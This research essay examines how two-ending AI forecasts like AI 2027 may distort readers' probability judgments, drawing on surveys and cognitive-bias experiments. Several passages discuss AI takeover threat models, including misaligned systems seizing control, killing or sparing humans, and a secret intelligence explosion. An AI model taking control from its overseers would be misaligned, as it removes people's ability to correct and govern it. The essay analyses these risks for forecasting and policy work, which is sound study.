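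Relative disempowerment looks like a middle outcome, and it could last. Kulveit and colleagues still regard it as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall, and they think it could plausibly end in extinction. They explain why people would lose influence more convincingly than why people would then lose their food and homes. Competition directly explains the loss of influence, but people would lose their food and homes only if nobody with power still cared enough to spare them a small share of a much larger economy.

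Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, large in scale and usually caused by one superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have destroyed public trust. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

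Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which spread quickly from one region to economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but most of those economies and supply chains recovered, so it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse.

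Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for leaving out effective opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts all make matters worse. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, for instance, but governments respond by watching them more closely. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and sometimes reverse the trend, perhaps well before the most capable systems exist. Expectations can also affect outcomes, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI might likewise cause social upheaval before advanced AI arrives.

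Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it because companies and states would have more to gain from AI as it improved. A country that limited its use of AI to protect its citizens could also fall behind countries that did not. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect more branch points than either account contains. For example, resistance could stop the slide or start a civil war. But Jedlička does not estimate how likely the branches are.

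These accounts are strong evidence against the idea that a single decision settles the future. They are weaker evidence for lasting middle outcomes, since both describe a middle period that ends badly. The length of that period still matters for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls on advanced AI for decisive risks, like those on nuclear weapons, and a network of regulators for accumulative risks, who would monitor different sectors and share warnings as financial regulators do. Someone who had read only about a sudden takeover would have little reason to ask for such a network.

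### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a long middle period that need not end badly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of their work, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects of AI will take decades. On this view AI resembles electricity or the internet, and even a very capable system will have these effects only after firms reorganise their work, build the necessary infrastructure and learn when they can rely on it. The advice to policymakers is to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", where diffusion means the spread of AI through the economy.

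AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this picture and argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI would spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control AI systems safely without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. A middle position in this debate is different from a middle outcome, because someone could be halfway between the two camps by giving each a 50 per cent chance of being entirely right.

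The two sides nevertheless agree on a good deal. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything those humans do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

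Much of their disagreement about middle outcomes is therefore about whether strong AGI is coming soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it solely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace of development. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that AI may eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but think the end of that gradual process is too distant to foresee or plan for. They don't claim that a middle period would be permanent, but their position supports one lasting several decades, which is long enough to matter for most laws and for everyone now of working age.

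When the essay appeared in November 2025, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. A year later, Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who joined the conversation, gave a median date of 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeoff driven by software alone in the next three years above 50 per cent, while Erdil put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

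Erdil's estimate implies at least an 80 per cent chance that no such takeoff happens by late 2029, and Kokotajlo's could imply a chance of nearly half. A story in which takeoff comes within three years therefore omits futures that both of them take seriously. In some of those futures, the same choice may only come later, but the delay would give governments time to pass laws and companies time to learn from their mistakes.

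The joint essay makes shared policy recommendations without settling these dates. It recommends that AI companies disclose their safety measures, independent auditors test the systems, and governments hire people who understand the technology. It also recommends that governments watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves inside a company, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

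### Survivors in the catastrophic ending

A catastrophic ending can also obscure a middle outcome in which a misaligned AI spares people. Nearly everyone dies in the race ending of *AI 2027*, although Lifland thought it less likely than not that a misaligned AI would kill all humans. He told AXRP that the AI could spare people, for example by moving everyone to Antarctica, and that this would slow its industrial expansion only a little. It might do so because it cared about humans very slightly or hoped for something in return from distant aliens who care about them. But it might also see people as a small risk and kill them, perhaps after scanning their brains.

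Kokotajlo made a similar distinction in the conversation with Patel. When Patel described him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that humans will probably lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially.

Suppose an AI takeover has a 60 per cent chance and 45 per cent of takeovers kill everyone. Extinction then has a 27 per cent chance, and survival under AI control has a 33 per cent chance. A headline could truthfully report either a 73 per cent chance that humanity survives or a 60 per cent chance that it loses control.

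Forethought would count many worlds with survivors as existential catastrophes. Its example is an AI that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves humans as humans have conserved giant pandas. This makes sense for someone concerned with the whole future of civilisation, but people alive today would care a great deal whether the AI moved them or killed them. How an AI treats people could also vary from one takeover to another. If it does, work that makes even misaligned systems more considerate has some value, which a reader could easily miss in a story where everyone dies.

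### Surveys that offer more than two answers

A single "probability of doom" doesn't show how experts divide the remaining probability. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked machine-learning researchers to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

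In its 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered at least in part, the median probabilities were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, in that order. Medians need not add up to 100, but those for the three middle grades total 55 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the two extremes. These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had never seen a modern chatbot.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers. About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good outcomes. Forethought's *Better Futures* cites this survey, among others, as evidence that its view of humanity's chances of survival is widely held. The results also show that many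 researchers spread their expectations across a wide range of outcomes.

The question is useful here because it is about the long run, so a respondent who expected a plateau to end in disaster should have counted it as a disaster. But the grades are vague. Some respondents who chose "on balance bad" may have meant mass unemployment, and others a permanent dictatorship. Experts in machine learning also aren't necessarily experts on how societies change.

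In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed a more specialised group, researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and about 75 answered. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely various causes were. The options included a superintelligence that seizes control, a gradual slide in which society pursues the wrong measures of success, war, and deliberate misuse. No single cause dominated, and respondents gave considerable probability to causes that were not on the list. The answers show that these specialists saw several routes to disaster, some of them slow, but they can't show how likely middle outcomes are because the question assumed a catastrophe.

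In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction. For superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, the figures were about 2 and 0.4 per cent. Both groups seemed to think that most AI disasters on that scale would leave survivors, although they made these forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

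In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of several hundred experts. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked which description would fit best. The experts gave roughly a quarter of the probability to rapid progress, a little more to slow progress, and about half to moderate progress. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they help in estimating how soon a takeoff might come but give little evidence about whether the results would be good.

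The number of outcomes such questions offer may affect the answers. Someone with no firm opinion who is offered five outcomes may assign some probability to each, which would make middle outcomes look more likely than the person believes. If the question offered only the two extremes, the same person could not assign any probability to middle outcomes.

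## Experiments on how a list of possibilities shapes probability judgments

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use them to judge the safety of reactors or nuclear waste stores, so it matters whether people notice when a branch is missing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six branches and a seventh category, "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell into each of the seven.

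Ninety-three college students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees with three branches missing. If the students in the smaller groups had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems". The table gives the average answers in per cent, from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later review by the same psychologists.

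| | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | |
| Starting system | 19.5 | | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | |
| Mischief | 5.1 | | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

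Students who saw the full tree assigned a combined 39 per cent to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who saw a tree without those branches added only 6 of those points to "all other problems" and assigned the rest to the battery, fuel system and engine. In the other group, "all other problems" gained 15 points when it should have gained 53.

Everyone received instructions stating that the listed categories probably did not cover all possibilities, and the form had a blank line for the remainder. The front page of *AI 2027* calls the story one of many possible futures, but the website gives readers less help than the form did, because it has no third ending to represent the others. The fault-tree results are therefore some evidence that people can treat two endings as the only possible outcomes despite a clear disclaimer. The evidence is not strong, because the students were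 dividing up 100 failures on a form, and few people do anything like that when they read a story.

A second study found the same neglect, and also found that people who saw pruned trees thought starting failures from all causes were less common. A story in which a scheming AI is the only route to catastrophe might likewise make readers underestimate the overall chance of catastrophe, since it doesn't remind them of wars or slow collapses. People also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. Splitting one disaster into two disastrous endings might therefore make disaster seem more likely without giving readers any new reason to expect it.

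### Why people neglect what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations for the low estimates of "all other problems". The first is *availability*, the tendency to judge things by how easily examples come to mind. A student who doesn't see the word "ignition" may not think of it. The second is ambiguity. Someone who does think of a faulty ignition switch may count it as a battery problem. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the diagram knew about cars and listed everything important.

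If credibility is the explanation, the students were fairly sensible, since it is often reasonable to infer that an expert left something out because it rarely happens. Readers of *AI 2027* could reason the same way, because its authors are well-informed forecasters who presumably wrote about the outcomes they took most seriously. But this inference would be much weaker than it looks, since the authors left most futures out because they had time to write only two endings in detail.

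Knowing the subject reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The 1978 experiments included professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and gave 6 per cent to "all other problems". Another 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave "all other problems" 21.5 per cent, when the right figure was 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing branches' probability to the right place, while students who saw the same pruned tree moved about a sixth. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, though. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who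 knew less, but still adjusted too little.

Most drivers have had a flat battery, and a mechanic can count real breakdowns. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so readers have no such experience to help them notice what an AI story leaves out. They are therefore more likely to overlook missing outcomes for AI than for cars, at least if they have not thought about the subject before.

### The pull towards equal shares

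The number of events on a list can also affect judgments. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each listed event, an effect called *partition dependence*. They suggest that people start with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. If so, a list of two events pulls each judgment towards 50 per cent, and a list of five pulls it towards 20 per cent.

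The wording of a question alone can suggest a list of possibilities. "Will Sunday be the hottest day next week?" suggests two, that it will or that it won't, while "Which day will be the hottest next week?" suggests seven. Someone who knows nothing about the weather might therefore start by giving Sunday a probability of one-half after the first question and one-seventh after the second.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a judgment as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. A simple version is

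J = (1 − w)B + w/n

where J is the stated probability, B is what the person would say without any pull, n is the number of listed outcomes, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a reader believes that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance, clear success 30 per cent, and each of three middle outcomes 20 per cent. Suppose also that w is 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the list could matter:

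| Outcomes listed | B for catastrophe | J for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 10% | 14% |
| Catastrophe, anything else | 10% | 26% |
| Catastrophe, clear success | 25% | 35% |

In the last row, the list omits outcomes to which the reader gives 60 per cent, so catastrophe has 10 of the remaining 40 points, or 25 per cent. This step is correct if the reader has agreed to set middle outcomes aside, but it becomes a mistake if they later forget having done so. The further rise from 25 to 35 per cent comes from the pull towards equal shares.

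Partition dependence is the best experimental reason to worry about the even-odds reading, but it doesn't always make people more afraid. With the same w, a reader who believed catastrophe had a 90 per cent chance would say 74 per cent after seeing two outcomes. *AI 2027* treats its race ending as the more likely one, so for readers who already agree, the two-ending form may weaken the message.

A longer list also shifts judgments toward equal shares for each outcome. If a person would otherwise give middle outcomes 30 per cent in total, and three of five listed outcomes are middle ones, the formula raises that total to 42 per cent. The 2016 AI Impacts survey therefore calls for caution, since the 55 per cent total for its three middle grades is close to the 60 per cent that equal shares would give. But the medians for single grades ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, so the respondents clearly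 did not just divide the probability equally among the five grades.

Clemen and Ulu aimed to reduce the bias. One way to do this, using the formula, is to ask a person about the same event with two lists of different lengths. If someone gives catastrophe 26 per cent on a list of two and 14 per cent on a list of five, the difference of 12 percentage points equals w × (1/2 − 1/5), so w is 0.4 and the underlying belief is 10 per cent. This works only if the pull is equally strong both times and the person doesn't try to match the second answer to the first.

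Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. For AI, the effect could be strong or weak. Hardly anyone knows how advanced AI will turn out, which should make w large. But many people who read a long scenario about AI already have firm opinions, and someone who has given the same probability for years will probably give it again.

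Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, found that partition dependence also occurs when people allocate money to beneficiaries and when they choose from a menu. It was weaker among people with relevant experience or strong preferences. Dividing money among recipients is closer to policymaking than estimating the causes of a breakdown is. A foundation that planned its AI spending under the headings "prevent takeover" and "everything else" might tend towards giving half to each. With five headings, the same beliefs might lead to a very different budget.

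A pull towards equal shares cannot explain all of the fault-tree results. The pruned trees had four categories, so an equal share was 25 per cent. In one group, "all other problems" should have received 46.8 per cent. A pull towards equal shares could have lowered that estimate only as far as 25 per cent, but the students gave it 14. Something else must have lowered it further, and a plausible explanation is that the students forgot the causes missing from the tree.

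### Describing the same outcome in more detail

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a broader account. They suppose that people judge the probability of *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

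s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but people usually see more support for the longer description because it reminds them of particular cases. Breaking up a description like this is called *unpacking*. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that people judge an event more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when its alternative is unpacked.

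Suppose that "AI takeover" has a support of 4 and "anything else" has a support of 6. The judged probability of takeover is then 40 per cent. Replacing "anything else" with a list that includes a plateau, a series of contained disasters and rule by a few companies might raise the support for the alternatives to 12, which would lower the judged probability of takeover to 25 per cent. If "anything else" were left unchanged and listing several ways for a takeover to happen raised the support for takeover from 4 to 9, its judged probability would be 60 per cent. In either case, the person would have learned no new facts, though the list might have reminded them of possibilities they had forgotten.

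Discussions of AI usually lump together the outcomes between the two extremes without examining them. Describing these outcomes separately should make people judge them more likely. It might also make people overestimate their likelihood, and support theory alone can't establish which description leads to the most accurate judgment.

A scenario, however, differs somewhat from an unpacked description because it follows one route to an outcome from start to finish instead of listing several. Support theory therefore fits survey questions and policy briefings better than it fits *AI 2027*, which gives a single route to each ending.

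The theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, a person's judgments of them should add up to 100 per cent. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which such pairs sometimes added up to more than 100 and sometimes to less. So if a survey finds that readers give takeover a 60 per cent chance, we can't safely conclude that they would give its absence 40.

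Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may partly help. Tversky and Koehler found that the judged probabilities of an event's parts tend to add up to more than the judged probability of the whole, and that this excess is smaller when people estimate how often something happens. But the fault-tree question already asked for a number out of every 100 failures, and the students still neglected the missing branches.

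### Sorting evidence into two bins

People may reduce a range of outcomes to two even when nobody lists only two. In six studies with 1,851 participants in total, Fisher and Keil (2018, *The Binary Bias*) found that people summarising graded evidence tend to sort it into two bins and compare the bins, neglecting how strong each item is.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one of the studies, in which 605 participants each read 17 claims about one topic, such as whether a new medication affects hunger. One claim might report that the medication made hunger 2 times more likely, and another that it made hunger 4 times less likely. Participants then chose a rating that summed up the evidence. Their ratings were associated with an "imbalance score", which Fisher and Keil calculated by subtracting the number of claims on one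 side from the number on the other, regardless of how strong the claims were.

If ten claims read "2 times more likely" and seven read "4 times less likely", a simple count favours more hunger by three. But each of the seven claims is equal to two halvings, so there are 14 halvings against ten doublings, and the combined evidence points slightly towards less hunger.

The same bias appeared with bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and when people judged menu prices or factories' carbon dioxide emissions. In all of these tasks, participants looked at many data points and could see how far each lay from the middle. A reader of *AI 2027* sees two stories and no data points, so the experiments do not show that a two-ending story makes people think in two categories.

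These results are more worrying for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by adding endings. A reader could go through five graded futures and remember three good ones and two bad ones. If the bias works this way for stories, readers might group a comfortable oligarchy with a flourishing democracy. Policies that improved the futures in which humanity survives would then seem to achieve nothing. However, judging a restaurant's prices is very different from judging the future of civilisation, and people may pay more attention to differences they care about morally.

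### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. In every case where an AI company hides a dangerous system *and* a whistleblower exposes it, the company hides the system. People who judge the longer prediction more probable commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which fits her description better.

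One objection is that respondents took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer logical. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group about a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. Expertise didn't remove the error either. Physicians made similar mistakes about patients' symptoms in 91 per cent of cases on average. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better with Linda when they rated the two statements directly, but 36 per cent still got it wrong.

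Details are especially persuasive when they supply a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the question instead paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of another man, Mr G., only 29 per cent made the error, because the age no longer helped explain the heart attack.

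The study closest to AI scenarios took place in July 1982 at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with an invasion, more than three times as high.

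No forecaster saw both questions, so it is not clear which estimate was further off. Those who saw only the suspension may not have thought of anything that could cause it, and the invasion might have been a useful reminder of one possible cause. Similarly, readers may reasonably worry more about AI takeover after *AI 2027* shows them how it could happen. But they are making an error if they think its story, with the stolen weights and leaked memo, is more likely than takeover by any route.

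Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to judge probability. People tend to think an outcome that needs a series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. This matters for the single-decision reading because the slowdown ending needs several more things to go right after the vote. Readers who find every step believable may think the whole sequence is about as likely as one step, and so overestimate the vote's effect.

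Middle outcomes, by contrast, could come about in many ways, none of which makes an obvious story. Detail in both endings could therefore make both seem too likely and everything else too unlikely, without making one ending seem more likely than the other.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. People tended to give the candidate they had imagined winning a better chance. Slovic and colleagues warned that merely discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. They cite scientists who raised remote dangers from recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and quickly regretted it when frightening scenarios filled the public debate.

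Slovic and colleagues also describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.7 with the number of deaths that two newspapers reported, although newspapers may also print more about whatever already worries people. People might similarly overestimate the chance that an AI kills nearly everyone in an afternoon and underestimate the chance of a gradual loss of political influence.

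Those estimates concerned deaths that happen every year, and voters in 1976 knew what an election looked like. Readers of an AI scenario have to imagine things that have never happened, and a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggests that how easily people can imagine an event can affect how likely they think it is. They told students about an invented disease supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought themselves more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely. An author who adds a middle outcome to a scenario may therefore have to make it as easy to picture as the two extremes, because a vague paragraph about institutional drift could make that outcome seem less likely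 to readers.

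## Experiments with best-case and worst-case scenario pairs

Business planners often write one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario, hoping that people who read both will be less sure of any single forecast. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this on 68 business students completing a forecasting course at Bilkent University. The students predicted the next week's demand for six mobile phones and tablets from graphs of demand over the previous 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs. A second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read a more strongly worded pair.

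The scenarios were a few sentences long. For one phone, the optimistic scenario mentioned good features and favourable reviews, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. In the mild version, demand might fall somewhat if customers heard about the dispute, and in the strong version it might fall significantly.

None of this affected the best forecast, which was 125 units for every product because the researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125. The table shows how far the students' forecasts were from 125 on average, and how good their production plans were.

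| | No scenarios (23 students) | Mild pair (23) | Strong pair (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.88 | 24.27 | 23.37 |
| Average chance of meeting demand | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665.2 | 628.4 | 642.9 |

Students who read a pair of scenarios made errors about 40 per cent larger than those made by students who read none. Forecasting software that used only the past figures had an average error of 10.67 units, lower than that of any group. Because the groups were small, the mild pair could plausibly have added anything from about 3 to 12 units of error. The difference between the mild and strong pairs was not statistically significant. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the stronger wording may not have worked as intended, or that people may find it hard to turn the strength of a verbal argument into a number.

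### Believing the story that fits the latest figures

People who extend a graph by eye tend to give too much weight to the last point, and the students did this even without scenarios. For the less noisy products, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 10.6 units for every 10 units that demand in the last week was above average, although it should have made almost no difference. Students who had read a pair of scenarios raised theirs by about 15.2 units.

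Goodwin and colleagues think the students adopted whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other. In *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal (2020) explain that the optimistic scenario gave students a reason to think a rise in demand meant better times, while the pessimistic scenario gave them an explanation for a fall. For example, demand for the phone with the supplier dispute dropped to 99 units in the final week, the lowest of the 20 weeks. The drop was noise, but a student who had just read about the dispute could easily have taken it for the start of a decline.

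This explanation is an inference from the pattern of errors. Nobody in the experiment read just one scenario, so we can't tell from the results whether a single scenario would have done as much harm. The students also had no way of knowing that the scenarios were irrelevant, and a real manager would be foolish to ignore a supplier dispute. But that doesn't explain why the scenarios made the students follow the last week's figure more closely.

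Reading scenarios did not make the students more optimistic or pessimistic on average, presumably because demand had just risen for some products and fallen for others. Readers of an AI scenario follow much the same news, so their errors might not cancel out. If they also adopt the ending that fits the latest events, a month of reports about deceptive AI systems could push many of them towards the race ending of *AI 2027* at the same time.

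### Overconfidence and production plans

The students also estimated the chance that demand would be within 5 per cent of their forecast. Even for a correct forecast of 125 units, that chance was only 38 per cent for the less noisy products and 20 per cent for the noisier ones. Goodwin and colleagues used the students' answers to calculate how much variation in demand the students assumed. For example, a student who forecasts 140 units and is 80 per cent sure of being within 5 per cent must be assuming a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 5.5 units. The true standard deviation was 12.5 units for half of the products and 25 for the others, but the answers implied an average of only about 5 or 6 in every group. Of the 408 answers, 402 implied too little variation.

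Reading about two opposite futures made no detectable difference to this overconfidence. Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, list a reduction in overconfidence among the experiment's findings, but the published numbers show no significant reduction. The question format may have made overconfidence harder to reduce. The students had to give a single figure first, and earlier research suggests that this makes people more overconfident, possibly because they stay close to that figure when they think about the range.

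Each student then decided how many units of each product to make, up to a total of 750. Making 125 of each would have given a 50 per cent chance of meeting demand and expected sales of 695.8 units, better on both measures than the average plan in any group. The bias towards equal shares that distorts probability judgments would therefore have helped with this task. Students without scenarios came closest. On average, a plan from this group was better on both measures than 12 or 13 of the 23 plans in the mild-pair group, while a mild-pair plan was better than only 3 or 4 of the plans made without scenarios.

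Most students in every group left some production capacity unused. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and shared out the unused capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly. The students who read scenarios therefore seem to have made worse plans because their forecasts were worse.

Participants still rated the scenarios above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. So if readers of a two-ending AI scenario say it helped them think about the future, that is weak evidence that their judgments improved.

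### How an opposite scenario changes the first

Those students were predicting what would actually happen, so a second scenario could reasonably have changed their answers. But it gives no reason to change an estimate of what would happen *if* the first scenario came true. Suppose a manager thinks demand would fall to 90 units if the supplier dispute dragged on. Reading about another future, in which excellent reviews push demand up to 140, might make the dispute seem less likely, but it isn't evidence about how the dispute would affect sales.

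Reading an opposite scenario can change how people judge the one they are asked to assume. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario was true. Some participants had read only that scenario, and others had also read its opposite. Those who had read both made higher forecasts for the best case and lower forecasts for the worst case, and were more confident in them.

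This is a *contrast effect*, in which something seems more extreme next to its opposite. In six studies, Windschitl and co-authors found a similar effect when people judged their chances of completing an unfamiliar task with a particular tool. Seeing a worse tool made them more optimistic, and seeing a better one made them less so.

A second scenario might help readers understand what the author means by vague words such as "strong demand". That could justify a small change to a forecast in either direction, but it wouldn't explain why forecasts consistently became more extreme. The effect might still be useful to someone who takes the best-case and worst-case forecasts as the ends of a range, because people usually make such ranges too narrow and contrast would widen them.

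The main worry for AI scenarios is that contrast could make the hopeful ending look better than it is. Someone who read only the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* might be alarmed that a small committee controls the world's most powerful technology. After reading the race ending, in which nearly everyone dies, the same person might hardly notice the committee. In the formula V = P × K, this reader would overestimate K, the average value of futures without a catastrophe, and would see little need for policies to prevent concentration of power. But the experiments measured forecasts of sales and share prices, not opinions about how good a future would be, and the effect could occur only in people who read both endings.

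### Pessimistic scenarios that people disregard

People sometimes ignore pessimistic scenarios they wrote themselves. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on predictions of when someone will finish a task. In the first, 78 students described how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best-case scenario, some a worst-case scenario and some a realistic one.

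If their scenarios came true, the best-case writers would finish an average of 2.4 days before the deadline and the worst-case writers 0.7 days after it. But all three groups predicted that they would really finish between 1.1 and 1.5 days early on average, with no significant difference between them. The students rated the worst-case scenarios 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility and the best-case ones 7.4. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of those the researchers could follow up did.

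Writing both scenarios did not help either. In a later experiment, some students wrote a best case and then a worst case, some wrote them in the opposite order, and others wrote neither. The three groups' final predictions did not differ significantly. On average, the optimistic scenarios implied finishing 3.0 days early and the pessimistic ones 0.4 days early. The students finished about 0.7 days early, so the pessimistic scenarios would have been a better guide.

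To test whether the earlier students had written worst cases that were too far-fetched to take seriously, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students to write either plausible or implausible scenarios about filing their tax returns. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic scenario expected to file 19.5 days before the deadline, compared with 11.9 days for those who wrote an implausible one. For pessimistic scenarios, plausibility made no significant difference.

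Another 98 students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would file. They expected writers of optimistic scenarios to file 21.6 days early and writers of pessimistic ones only 6.4 days early. If anything, these readers gave the scenarios too much weight. Among writers with known filing dates, those with pessimistic scenarios filed about a week earlier than their readers had predicted, and those with optimistic scenarios filed more than nine days later than predicted.

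Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks because they want to finish early and think they can overcome any obstacles. The difference between writers and readers might also be partly because the writers knew more about their own circumstances. Still, a lack of control would help explain why imagining a win for the less favoured candidate affected people's forecasts in John Carroll's study of the 1976 US election, since voters cared who won but could do little about it.

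Most readers of *AI 2027* are in a similar position, so they probably won't dismiss the race ending just because it is unpleasant. People who run AI companies are more like the students predicting their own tax returns. They might accept that a rival's system could escape control but expect to solve any such problem in their own.

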